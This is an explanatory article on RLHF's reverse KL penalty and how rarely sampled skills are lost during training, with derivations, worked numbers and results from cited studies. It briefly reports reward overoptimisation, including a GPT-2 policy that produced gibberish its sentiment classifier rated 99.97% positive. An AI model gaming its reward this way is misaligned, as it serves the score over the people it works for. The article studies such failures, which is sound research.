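# Reverse KL and the loss of rarely sampled skills in RLHF

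## What is the KL penalty in RLHF, and what do "forward" and "reverse" mean?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It starts from a model that can already write fluent text and follow instructions, and makes the answers people prefer more probable. A penalty on the distance from the starting model limits how much the model can change. Most implementations measure that distance with the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and this choice matters for abilities that the starting model shows only occasionally.

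### The objective

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard recipe in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions, usually by having it imitate written examples. They then ask people to compare answers to the same prompt and train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. Finally, the language model generates answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring answers more likely.

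The model in training is the policy, written pi, and pi(y|x) is the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. A frozen copy of the model from before this last step is the reference model, ref. With r(x, y) for the reward model's score, training tries to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − beta · KL(pi||ref)

where the expectation runs over the training prompts and over the policy's own responses. The number beta sets the strength of the penalty: a large beta holds the policy near the reference, while a small one leaves it freer to chase reward.

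In practice the optimiser works with a corrected reward for each sampled response:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − beta · log[pi(y|x) / ref(y|x)]

The second term, averaged over the policy's samples, equals beta times the divergence. A response that is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference has its reward reduced by 2.3 · beta. A response that has become ten times less probable gains the same amount, but only when the policy samples it. Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the log ratio is a sum over tokens. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual setup, in which the reward is given at the end of the response and the penalty is applied at each token.

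### Where the penalty came from

The KL penalty is older than RLHF. In KL control, a branch of control theory, an agent maximises reward but is penalised for departing from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied this method to networks that had learned to write melodies and molecular formulas from data. The melodies tended to lack direction, so they rewarded the network for following rules of music theory and used the penalty to preserve what it had learned, including the diversity of its output. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied the method to chatbots and split the penalty into two terms. The log ref term favours responses that are probable under the reference model, and the −log pi term acts as an entropy bonus, which favours spreading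 probability over many responses.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, combined the penalty with a reward model learned from human comparisons and applied both to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Without the penalty, a policy rewarded only by a sentiment classifier continued quite different story openings with the same string of gibberish, which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. Using an entropy bonus instead only made the gibberish more varied, while the penalty kept the text readable by keeping the policy close to the reference model.

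A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) argued that the penalty should keep the policy's outputs close to those the reward model was trained on and deter the policy from "collapsing to a single mode". The paper's experiments strongly supported the first reason. As the researchers optimised harder against the reward model, human ratings of the summaries rose and then fell, until the model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference. The second reason is less secure, because only the entropy term of the penalty encourages variety. The other term favours responses that are already likely under the reference model, which discourages those it rarely gives.

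Many other ways of restraining the policy have come and gone since. Lambert still finds the KL penalty in most RLHF implementations in 2026.

### Two directions of one divergence

For two distributions P and Q over the same responses, the KL divergence is

KL(P||Q) = Σ P(y) · log[P(y) / Q(y)]

KL(P||Q) is zero when P and Q agree everywhere and positive otherwise. It is an average weighted by P, so swapping the two distributions generally changes the result. The reverse KL, KL(pi||ref), averages over the current policy's outputs, while the forward KL, KL(ref||pi), averages over the reference's outputs.

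Take a prompt with two kinds of answer, A and B. The reference gives A 90% of the time and B 10%. After some training the policy gives A 99% of the time and B 1%. In natural logarithms (the unit is then the nat):

Reverse: 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.90) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.10) = 0.094 − 0.023 = 0.071

Forward: 0.90 · ln(0.90/0.99) + 0.10 · ln(0.10/0.01) = −0.086 + 0.230 = 0.144

Both sums register that B has become ten times rarer. In the forward sum this fact carries the reference's weight of 0.10 and makes up the whole cost. In the reverse sum it carries the policy's weight of 0.01 and has a negative sign, so it *lowers* the total. What the reverse KL charges for is the growth of A. The gap widens as B recedes:

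| Policy's share of B (reference: 10%) | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.511 | 0.368 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.071 | 0.144 |
| 0.01% | 0.105 | 0.596 |

The top row shows the opposite case, in which the policy adopts an answer that the reference rarely gave. Here the reverse penalty is larger than the forward one. This suits the penalty's original purpose, since an unreliable reward model does the most harm when it leads the policy to produce text that the reference would hardly ever write.

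The reverse KL is also easier to estimate. The policy already generates responses during training, and estimating KL(pi||ref) only requires computing the probabilities of those responses under both models. Estimating the forward KL requires samples from the reference model.

The names come from statistics, where "forward" usually means that the distribution to be imitated comes first. Usage varies, so the order of the two arguments is a safer guide than the label. For example, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, calls KL(pi||ref) the forward KL.

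### Modes, and the picture of two peaks

A mode is a peak of a distribution. For a language model, it can mean a group of similar responses, such as all the solutions to a problem that use the same method. Writers often call reverse KL *mode-seeking*, meaning that it fits some modes of the target distribution and ignores others, and forward KL *mass-covering*, meaning that it spreads probability over all of them.

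The standard illustration of both terms fits a single Gaussian (a bell curve) to a target distribution with two peaks. *Divergence measures and message passing* (Minka, 2005) gives a careful version. If the peaks are alike and far enough apart, the best fit under the reverse KL sits on one of them and leaves out the other. The best fit under the forward KL stretches across both.

The two fits differ because the reverse KL averages over the fitted curve, while the forward KL averages over the target. Any probability the fitted curve places in the empty valley between the peaks therefore greatly increases the reverse KL, and a single bell cannot reach both peaks without filling the valley. Filling the valley adds little to the forward KL, but missing a peak adds a lot. When the peaks differ, the reverse fit keeps the one with the larger total mass, which need not be the taller.

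Minka also gives an example in which two binary variables are both 1 with probability 3/4 and both 0 with probability 1/4, but the approximation must treat them as independent. Minimizing the reverse KL drops the smaller mode and keeps only "both 1". Minimizing the forward KL keeps both modes but gives 3/8 of the probability to combinations in which the variables disagree, which never occur. Mass-covering therefore has a drawback too, since for a language model the counterpart of those combinations would be responses that belong to no sensible mode.

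In both examples the approximation is too simple to match the target, because a single bell curve cannot have two peaks and independent variables cannot always agree. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) repeated the two-peak example with a distribution that could take any shape, and minimizing either direction of KL recovered both peaks. A policy in RLHF starts as an exact copy of its reference, so it can evidently represent every mode the reference has. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2023) nonetheless uses the two-peak example to explain why RLHF reduces the variety of a model's answers, but this explanation is disputed.

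### Rare skills and pass@k

Suppose a model attempts a combinatorics problem many times. In most attempts it tries induction and fails, but in one out of a hundred it sets up a generating function and succeeds. More generally, for a given prompt and competence, let p be the probability that the reference model's response displays that competence. When p is small, the competence is a rare skill on that prompt.

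Some skills are rare only because few prompts call for them. A model may translate from Faroese correctly almost every time someone asks, even though few people ask. On those prompts p is close to 1, and a policy that lost the ability would differ from the reference in nearly every response. The penalty would capture this difference only if the training set included Faroese prompts, because the objective averages only over training prompts. Much research on forgetting concerns losses of this sort. Lambert reviews experiments in which reinforcement learning on a new task damaged performance on earlier tasks less than supervised fine-tuning did. A model could do well on such a test and still have lost a solution that it used to produce once in a hundred responses to its training prompts.

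The usual instrument for finding rare skills is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single sample succeeds with probability p and the samples are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.01, pass@1 is 1% and pass@100 is 63%. If training cuts p to 0.0001, pass@1 falls by about one percentage point, which ordinary evaluation noise would hide, but pass@100 drops from 63% to 1%.

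Averaging over a benchmark can hide the loss even more. If a benchmark pairs this problem with an easier one on which training raises the success rate from 60% to 95%, mean pass@1 rises from about 31% to 48%, while mean pass@100 falls from 82% to 50%. The pattern to look for is therefore a rise in pass@k at small k and a fall at large k. However, pass@k measures only whether answers are correct, not how the model reached them, so a rare method can vanish without changing pass@k if a common method also solves the problem.

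### Preference pairs and checkers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises the same objective without a separate reward model. Wang and colleagues explain that it writes the reward in terms of the log ratio between policy and reference, so the policy can learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. DPO needs only a fixed set of these pairs, and *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) points out that it requires no sampling from the policy during training.

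Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) still samples responses but scores them with a checker instead of a reward model, such as a program that compares a final answer with the known solution or runs tests on code. A correct response usually earns 1 and an incorrect one 0. Lambert traces the spread of RLVR from Tülu 3 to DeepSeek R1. Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe, used it on about 10,000 prompts to improve skills such as mathematics. DeepSeek R1 is a reasoning model trained with RLVR at large scale.

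Much of the recent evidence on rare skills comes from RLVR, because measuring pass@k at large k means drawing hundreds of responses to a prompt and finding any that are correct. A checker does this easily and identifies an unusual solution as reliably as a common one. Reward models, however, have biases. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports a reward model that was biased towards longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher 63% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time. If a terse style of answer disappeared under such a reward, it would be hard to tell whether the KL penalty had failed to preserve it or the reward had eliminated it.

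Applying results from RLVR to RLHF requires some care. In RLVR, all correct answers earn the same reward, whereas in RLHF a reward model ranks good answers against one another. The penalty may also be far weaker. Ziegler and colleagues used a beta of 0.03 or 0.1 for summarisation, with rewards scaled to a variance of 1, while GX-Chen and colleagues cite 0.001 as a common value today.

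## How little does the objective charge for losing a rare skill?

The KL penalty is easy to calculate for the combinatorics problem with the unusual generating-function solution. The reference model uses that method in one response out of a hundred. Suppose training removes it entirely and leaves the relative frequencies of all other responses unchanged.

### The price of deletion

Let p be the reference model's total probability for responses that use the rare method. Once the policy gives them probability zero, its other probabilities must still add up to one, so each of them grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p). Every response that the policy can still produce then has the same log ratio to the reference. The reverse KL averages over exactly those responses, so it equals that log ratio:

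KL(pi||ref) = −log(1 − p)

For p = 0.01 the divergence is 0.01005 nats, and for any small p it is almost exactly p. No other way of deleting the mode gives a smaller divergence, because changing the relative frequencies of the remaining responses would only add to it. Samples from the new policy also look unremarkable, because each sampled response has a log ratio of 0.01005 and the responses whose probability changed drastically no longer appear.

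The forward KL averages over the reference model's responses, of which a fraction p still use the deleted method. For these the ratio ref/pi has a zero in the denominator, so the price is infinite. That sounds like a guarantee against deletion. But the output layer of a language model gives every token some positive probability, so in practice training shrinks a mode without ever reaching zero. If the policy cuts the mode's share from p to q and rescales everything else, the prices are

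Reverse: q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

Forward: p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

For a skill that starts at 1%, in nats:

| Share that remains | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0067 | 0.0141 |
| 0.01% | 0.0095 | 0.0362 |
| One in a million | 0.01004 | 0.0822 |
| Zero | 0.01005 | infinite |

When q falls to one in a million, the skill is lost for most purposes, since even 100,000 samples would have less than a one in ten chance of containing an example. The forward KL for this loss is about eight times the reverse KL, but it is still only 0.082 nats. It is small because p multiplies the logarithm. For small p, the forward KL is roughly p · [log(p/q) − 1]. Each further tenfold cut in q adds 0.023 nats, so q would have to fall to about 10^−46 for the forward KL to reach one nat.

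### How much divergence a training run uses

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compares reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n. Picking the better of two responses gives a divergence of 0.19 nats, about twenty times the divergence from deleting a 1% skill. Best-of-1,000 gives about 6 nats and best-of-60,000 about 10. Reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-n in the paper's experiments, although most of them had no KL penalty.

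More recent work on how much a run should diverge suggests a similar scale. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They found that the true reward a policy can gain grows roughly with the square root of its KL budget, up to a ceiling set by the amount of preference data. The useful budget is about the logarithm of the number of comparisons that bear on a prompt. Their largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons, so the rule, taken literally, gives a budget of at most 12.6 nats.

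A policy could drop much of the reference model's behaviour within such a KL budget. Solving −log(1 − P) = K for P gives the share of that behaviour, on a given prompt, that the policy could drop with a divergence of K nats. The share is 63% at one nat and 99.7% at the divergence of best-of-1,000.

The increase in KL from losing a rare skill can look even smaller in training logs, because many of them average the KL over tokens. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) list a KL of 0.05 for a version of Llama-2-7B whose answers averaged 131 tokens. This must be a per-token figure, since the entropy listed beside it, 0.92, would be implausibly low for a whole answer. The KL per answer is therefore about 6.6 nats. Deleting a skill sampled 1% of the time adds less than 0.0001 per token. The objective also averages over prompts,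 so if the skill can be used on only one training prompt in fifty, the average increase is another fifty times smaller.

Gao and colleagues warn against reading too much into a KL total for a similar reason. A very small, well-aimed change can substantially alter a policy's behaviour while adding little KL, and other changes add KL without affecting the reward.

### When deletion raises the objective

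A low price does not by itself make deletion worthwhile. Suppose the common responses earn an average reward of R and the rare mode earns R − d, so that d is its shortfall. If the policy stays equal to the reference, the objective is R − p · d, with no penalty. If it deletes the mode, the average reward rises to R and the penalty is −beta · log(1 − p). Deletion comes out ahead when

d > beta · [−log(1 − p)/p]

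The bracket is 1.0005 for a mode with a share of 0.1%, 1.005 at 1%, 1.05 at 10% and only 1.39 at 50%. Deleting a rare mode therefore improves the objective when its reward shortfall d exceeds roughly beta, almost regardless of how rare the mode is. This is because deleting a mode with share p raises expected reward by p · d and adds a KL penalty of about p · beta, so both scale with p.

Rarity does affect whether anyone would notice the loss. If rewards have a variance of 1, beta is 0.1, and a 1% mode scores 0.2 below the rest, deleting that mode raises the average reward by 0.002 and the KL penalty by 0.001. A developer would need about a million responses to measure the average reward to within 0.001. Both changes would also look like ordinary successful training, which raises the reward and the KL.

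Under this condition, the objective favors keeping a rare skill that scores well. On the combinatorics problem, a checker would give the rare method a reward of 1 and the common one 0. Deleting the rare method would reduce the average reward by 0.01 and add to the penalty. The objective is therefore higher when the policy keeps such solutions, so if training with a checker still loses them, the cause must be the training process.

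When a rare skill scores slightly worse than the alternatives, beta determines whether the objective favors dropping it entirely over keeping it at its original frequency. At the now common beta of 0.001, a reward shortfall of just over 0.001 would be enough to favor dropping it.

### The tilted distribution

Keeping a mode intact and deleting it are two extremes, and the best policy usually lies between them. Since the penalty is an average over the policy's own samples, the whole objective fits into one expectation:

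E_pi[r − beta · log(pi/ref)] = −beta · E_pi[log(pi / (ref · exp(r/beta)))]

Dividing ref · exp(r/beta) by its sum over all responses, Z, turns it into a probability distribution:

pi*(y|x) = ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/beta) / Z(x)

The objective then becomes

beta · log Z − beta · KL(pi||pi*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when pi equals pi*, so pi*, the reference distribution tilted towards high rewards, is the exact optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a compact version of this proof and traces it to control theory and variational inference.

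Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/beta) is the evidence from the reward, and pi* is the posterior. They contrast this with plain reward maximisation, where the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or shares it among several if they tie. This collapse would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the optimiser explored perfectly. On their account, the KL penalty preserves the variety of the original model. With the penalty, the optimal policy is close to the reference model when beta is very large and approaches the collapsed policy as beta approaches zero.

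By the last formula, removing a skill that has a share p* under the optimal policy pi* lowers the objective by −beta · log(1 − p*). For a 1% share, this is 0.001 units of reward when beta is 0.1, and 0.00001 when beta is 0.001. A policy without the skill can therefore come extremely close to the best attainable score.

Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one compares two of them:

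pi*(y1)/pi*(y2) = [ref(y1)/ref(y2)] · exp[(r(y1) − r(y2))/beta]

GX-Chen and colleagues build much of their analysis on this ratio. It applies to modes as well as to single responses if all the responses in a mode earn the same reward. (If they do not, the factor exp(r/beta) has to be averaged over the mode, which gives its best responses most of the weight.)

When two responses earn equal rewards, the exponential equals 1, and they keep the ratio they had under the reference, whatever the value of beta. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by a common method 30% of the time and by a rare one 1% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 69%. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a beta of 0.1, the optimum gives the common method 96.8%, the rare one 3.2% and wrong answers about 0.01%. The rare method becomes about three times as frequent. GX-Chen and colleagues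 still count such an optimum as lacking diversity, because no choice of beta can raise a rare correct answer relative to a common one. Whether this counts as collapse depends on the standard of comparison, since the optimum preserves the reference model's balance between correct methods, which was already uneven.

If a mode's reward is lower than the others' by beta, its probability shrinks by a factor of 2.7 relative to theirs, so a 1% skill falls to 0.37%. A shortfall of five times beta reduces that skill to about one in 15,000 samples, and ten times beta to about one in two million. At the exact optimum, everything the reference model can produce keeps some probability, but a moderate shortfall relative to beta effectively removes a rare skill. When beta is small, a tiny difference in reward is enough to do this. A reward gap of 0.1 changes the ratio between two modes by a factor of 2.7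 at a beta of 0.1, about 22,000 at 0.01, and e^100, or about 10^43, at 0.001.

The same exponential can also make a rare skill more likely. Two responses become equally likely when the rarer one's reward advantage equals beta times the log of the ratio of their reference probabilities. For a 1% skill competing with a 99% alternative, that advantage is 4.6 · beta, which is 0.46 at a beta of 0.1 and only 0.0046 at 0.001. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the rule on a toy problem with two good answers, where the less likely answer had a reward of 1.0 and the more likely one 0.75. The rule predicted that the two would become equally likely at a beta of about 0.13, and the trained policy switched to favoring the higher-reward answer between 0.15 and 0.10. When the penalty is weak, a small difference in reward can therefore determine whether a rare skill is lost or becomes common.

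### Why a competent rare answer may score lower

Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two rewards equals the log odds that a rater prefers one response to the other. If 80% of raters prefer answer A and 20% prefer answer B, the gap is log 4, or 1.39. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, substitute this gap into the tilted distribution, where dividing it by beta raises the odds to the power 1/beta. With a beta of 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, odds of 4 to 1 become 4^10 to 1, so the policy gives answer A 99.9999% of the time. By their count, most published values of beta lie between 0.01 and 0.1.

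They apply the result to a hypothetical geometry problem. Among the solutions that raters prefer, 60% use synthetic geometry and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates lead to the right answer. If beta is 0.1 and the two methods are equally common in the reference policy, coordinate solutions would fall to 1.7% of the trained policy's output. If they had started at 1%, they would fall to about one in 5,700. No rater in this example thinks coordinate geometry is bad, but a slight majority preference for synthetic geometry is enough to produce a reward gap four times beta. The exact figures assume that developers leave the reward on its Bradley–Terry scale, but many rescale it before training.

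Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, but without the penalty the optimum would be even more concentrated, and a larger beta would reduce the amplification. Their underlying objection is that beta controls both how varied the policy is and how closely it follows the reference, so developers who want a policy to move far from its reference must accept a less varied one.

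#### Familiar text

Raters may also have a taste that works against rare answers in particular. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call it typicality bias: people favour text that is familiar and easy to process. The psychology behind the idea includes the mere-exposure effect (people come to like what they meet often) and evidence that easily read statements seem more truthful. The paper adds the bias to the reward as a separate term:

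r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + a · log ref(y|x)

Here r_true is the real quality of the response, the log probability under a base model measures how typical the response is, and a is the strength of the bias.

To estimate a, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical response tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of a was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. An increase of one standard deviation in typicality raised the odds of being rated more helpful by 42% to 47%. The effect persisted but was somewhat smaller when they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness.

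With this term in the reward, the tilted distribution becomes

pi*(y|x) ∝ ref(y|x)^(1 + a/beta) · exp(r_true(x, y)/beta)

The policy no longer keeps the reference ratio between equally good answers. It raises that ratio to a power greater than 1, which favours the more common answer. The estimate a = 0.57 from *Verbalized Sampling* can't be used directly to calculate this exponent, because the paper's regression used the average log probability *per token*, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. Using it anyway, with beta = 0.1, would give an enormous exponent of 6.7.

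A rough calculation in matching units gives a more modest result. The single choice of a 1% method over a 99% one lowers the solution's log probability by about 4.6 nats. If both solutions are 300 tokens long and their remaining tokens are equally likely on average, the difference is 0.015 nats per token, and the typicality term lowers the reward by about 0.009. This would reduce the rare method's share relative to the common one by 8% at a beta of 0.1, and by a factor of about 6,000 at a beta of 0.001.

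Other explanations also fit the data. Two responses with equal correctness ratings can differ in clarity or completeness, and a well-organised answer may be both more typical and more helpful. In a second check in *Verbalized Sampling*, five base models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs across four preference datasets. That check did not hold quality constant, and GPT-4 rather than people had labelled one of the datasets. If the bias is real, though, collecting more comparisons will not remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward would preserve the bias, because it is in the preferences themselves.

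Lambert lists other rater biases that can enter the reward, including preferences for certain formatting and for answers that agree with the user. Another is prefix bias, in which the beginning of a response disproportionately influences the rater's choice. This could count against an unusual method that is apparent from the first line.

#### Errors in the reward model

Rare answers also give a reward model little to learn from. If developers draw both responses in each comparison from the reference model, a skill that appears in 1% of responses appears in about 2% of the pairs, so for most prompts no rater judges it. Aouad and colleagues model the extreme case, in which the policy has no information about responses outside the comparison data and its best estimate for each of them is the average. A real reward model generalises from other examples, sometimes wrongly. The labels are also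 noisy. Korbak and colleagues cite two early RLHF projects in which annotators agreed 68% and 72% of the time.

Random error raises some scores and lowers others, so it doesn't specifically penalize rare skills, but with a small beta it can still eliminate most of them. If ten methods deserve the same reward and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest-scoring method will typically score about 0.05 above the runner-up. At a beta of 0.1, this gap changes the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of 1.6, and the optimal policy keeps all ten methods. At a beta of 0.001, the factor is above 10^21, and the optimal policy keeps only the highest-scoring method. A method that the reference model uses 1% of the time is nearly as likely to score highest as a common one, but it still disappears in about nine cases out of ten.

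### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues describe a different way for the optimum to ignore what people want. They ask when a policy would reproduce the preferences in the reward model, so that an answer favoured by 30% of raters appears 30% of the time. Under the tilted distribution this happens only if beta is 1 and the reference model is indifferent between the answers. Otherwise the reference model's leanings carry over. For two answers, let u be the reference model's relative probability for the first and v the relative probability that the reward alone would give it. The optimal policy's share is then

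u · v / [u · v + (1 − u) · (1 − v)]

As u approaches 0 or 1, so does the result, and v stops mattering. The paper calls this limit *preference collapse* and warns that the model would then completely disregard minority opinions. A flawless reward model would not fix the problem, and the paper argues that replacing the KL with any other f-divergence would not fix it either.

The claim about minorities needs care, because the answer that disappears is the one the *reference model* rarely gives, and most raters may prefer it. Suppose the reference model gives an answer 1% of the time and 70% of raters favour it. With a beta of 1, which the paper's argument assumes, the optimal policy gives that answer only 2.3% of the time. With a beta of 0.1, the policy gives it 98% of the time, because the raters' odds of 7 to 3 are raised to the tenth power and outweigh the answer's low probability under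 the reference model. A small beta is the main reason the policy suppresses the views of a minority of raters, as in the 80/20 example. At either setting, the policy rarely expresses an opinion that few raters share and the reference model seldom expresses.

The use of the term "preference collapse" has also changed. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) use it for what happens without a KL penalty. Xiao and colleagues also analyse that case, but they use the term for a bias that remains when the penalty is present.

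As evidence that the extreme case occurs, they drew two random responses to each prompt and compared the reference model's probabilities for them. With both Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, a small open model, one response was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suggest that length may be the cause, since each additional token lowers a response's probability. If so, the finding is weak evidence about how often the model expresses each opinion. A model can word the same view in countless ways, and the probability that it expresses the view is the sum of the probabilities of all those wordings. One 200-token answer may be vastly less probable than one 100-token answer even if the model expresses the two answers' views equally often.

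The researchers tried removing the reference model's influence by replacing the KL penalty with a pure entropy bonus, whose optimum matches the reward model's preferences exactly. OPT-1.3B then stopped producing natural text, and its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, rose from about 7 to 2,344. Most possible strings of tokens are nonsense that the reward model has not been trained to reject, and only their low probability under the reference model keeps the trained model from producing them. Low reference probability also suppresses rare skills, because the tilted distribution gives the same probability to any two responses with the same reference probability and reward.

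## Why does training lose more than the objective prescribes?

The exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the tilted distribution, leaves some probability on everything the reference model can produce and keeps equally rewarded answers in their original proportions. With a checker that awards 1 or 0, no correct response should become rarer at all. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, prove that the optimum multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor:

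exp(1/beta) / [1 − c + c · exp(1/beta)]

Here c is the reference model's chance of answering correctly. The factor is never below 1, so pass@k cannot fall at any k.

Yet trained models do lose correct answers. Wu and colleagues compared ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small reasoning model trained with RLVR, with its starting model on 3,404 questions, allowing 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question and 2,048 at each of the others. The trained model solved 48 questions that the starting model failed, but failed 175 that the starting model solved. The losses must therefore come from the training process.

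### What a batch of samples misses

Much of RLVR uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. In a group of 16, a response with probability 0.001 has a 98.4% chance (0.999^16) of being absent. Ten passes through the training set would draw 160 responses to the prompt and still have an 85% chance of missing it. When a group lacks the rare response, the update makes any other correct responses in the group more likely, and the rare one becomes less likely relative to them.

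The update is still correct when averaged over all possible groups, because the few groups that contain the rare response raise its probability by a large amount. But a training run draws only a handful of groups per prompt, and most rare responses never appear in them. As a response becomes rarer, the next group is even less likely to contain it.

Removing the sampling noise would not solve the problem. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse exact gradient ascent on the expected reward. Their policy has one adjustable score, or logit, for each outcome, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For two outcomes i and j,

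d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

where a is the outcome's advantage, its reward minus the policy's current average. Two correct answers have the same advantage, but each answer's own probability multiplies it, so the more common answer pulls ahead.

The effect is large in the earlier example, where the reference model solves a problem by a common method 30% of the time, by a rare one 1% of the time, and fails otherwise. When we solve the equations without a penalty, the rare method's share first rises to about 1.1%, then falls to 0.23% by the time the policy is right 99% of the time. The tilted distribution with a small beta would give it a 3.2% share. The rare method falls from one in 31 correct answers to one in 432, even though the checker rewards both methods equally and every gradient is exact.

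If all outcomes earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and training doesn't change the policy. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that collapse is inevitable even in this case. They acknowledge that a KL penalty opposes the drift towards collapse. The result also depends on the optimiser. A natural-gradient update, which changes each log probability in proportion to its advantage, would keep the two correct methods at their original ratio.

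### Questions lost and gained

Wu and colleagues define a model's *empirical support* as the set of questions it answers correctly at least once in n samples. A question enters the set with probability equal to the model's pass@n on it, so questions that the model solves far less often than once per n attempts rarely appear. Even 8,192 failures in a row show only, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below 0.037%.

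An evaluation with thousands of samples can therefore detect abilities that almost never show up in training. If a model solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts, 8,192 samples will almost certainly include a success, but more than 99% of training groups of 16 will contain none.

The paper's counts for six language models trained with RLVR, each compared with the checkpoint it started from, are:

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
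|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Losses exceed gains in every row, but some of the differences are small. If training had no effect on coverage, a question that only one of the two models solved would be equally likely to count as a gain or a loss. Chance could easily produce the splits for Phi4 and OLMo, but not those for ProRL and Skywork. OLMo still solved 88% of the questions it could solve before training, and the other five models still solved at least 93%.

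On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL-1.5B-v1, an earlier checkpoint, answered 28% of questions correctly in a single attempt, compared with 4% for its starting model. With 1,024 attempts per question, the starting model solved 40% and ProRL solved 30%.

The losses also accumulated during training. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On a benchmark of olympiad problems, lost questions rose from 22 at step 30 to 61 at step 300, while gained questions fell from 13 to 5. Pass@256 dropped from 88.0% to 79.7%. DAPO's developers recommend dropping the KL penalty, and if Wu and colleagues did so, these losses occurred without one.

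Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on written solutions kept or increased coverage on all six mathematics benchmarks, while DAPO, starting from the same model and dataset, reduced it on four. On one of them, Minerva, DAPO scored higher with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%) but much lower with 256 (55.2% against 66.9%). This fits the sampling explanation, since supervised fine-tuning does not depend on the model producing a rare solution itself. But written solutions also give the model new information, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of sampling.

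Training also seems to have made unfamiliar reasoning less likely in general. The researchers measured the perplexity of solutions written by another model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ProRL and its starting model. Perplexity rose from 1.70 to 2.12 on the AIME 2024 competition questions that ProRL could no longer solve, and from 8.76 to 14.91 on those that neither model could solve.

The proof that pass@k cannot fall applies to prompts where the policy has reached the optimum. These results are for benchmark questions, where changes depend partly on how training generalises. The checkers may also accept a correct final answer reached by bad reasoning, and over thousands of attempts even rare false acceptances can affect the counts. Wu and colleagues compared complete training recipes and say that matched experiments would be needed to identify which component is responsible.

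### A pull that fades with the mode

The KL penalty should pull a mode back when its share falls too low. The strength of the pull depends on the direction of the KL, as a model with only two modes shows. Let z be the rare mode's logit relative to the other's, so that its share is q = 1/(1 + e^−z), and let p be its share under the reference model. A small change in z changes q at the rate q · (1 − q). Differentiating the two KL divergences with respect to z gives these upward pulls, before multiplying by beta:

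Reverse: q · (1 − q) · [log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q))]

Forward: p − q

For a mode that starts at 1%:

| Current share | Reverse KL pull | Forward KL pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.0035 | 0.0050 |
| 0.1% | 0.0023 | 0.0090 |
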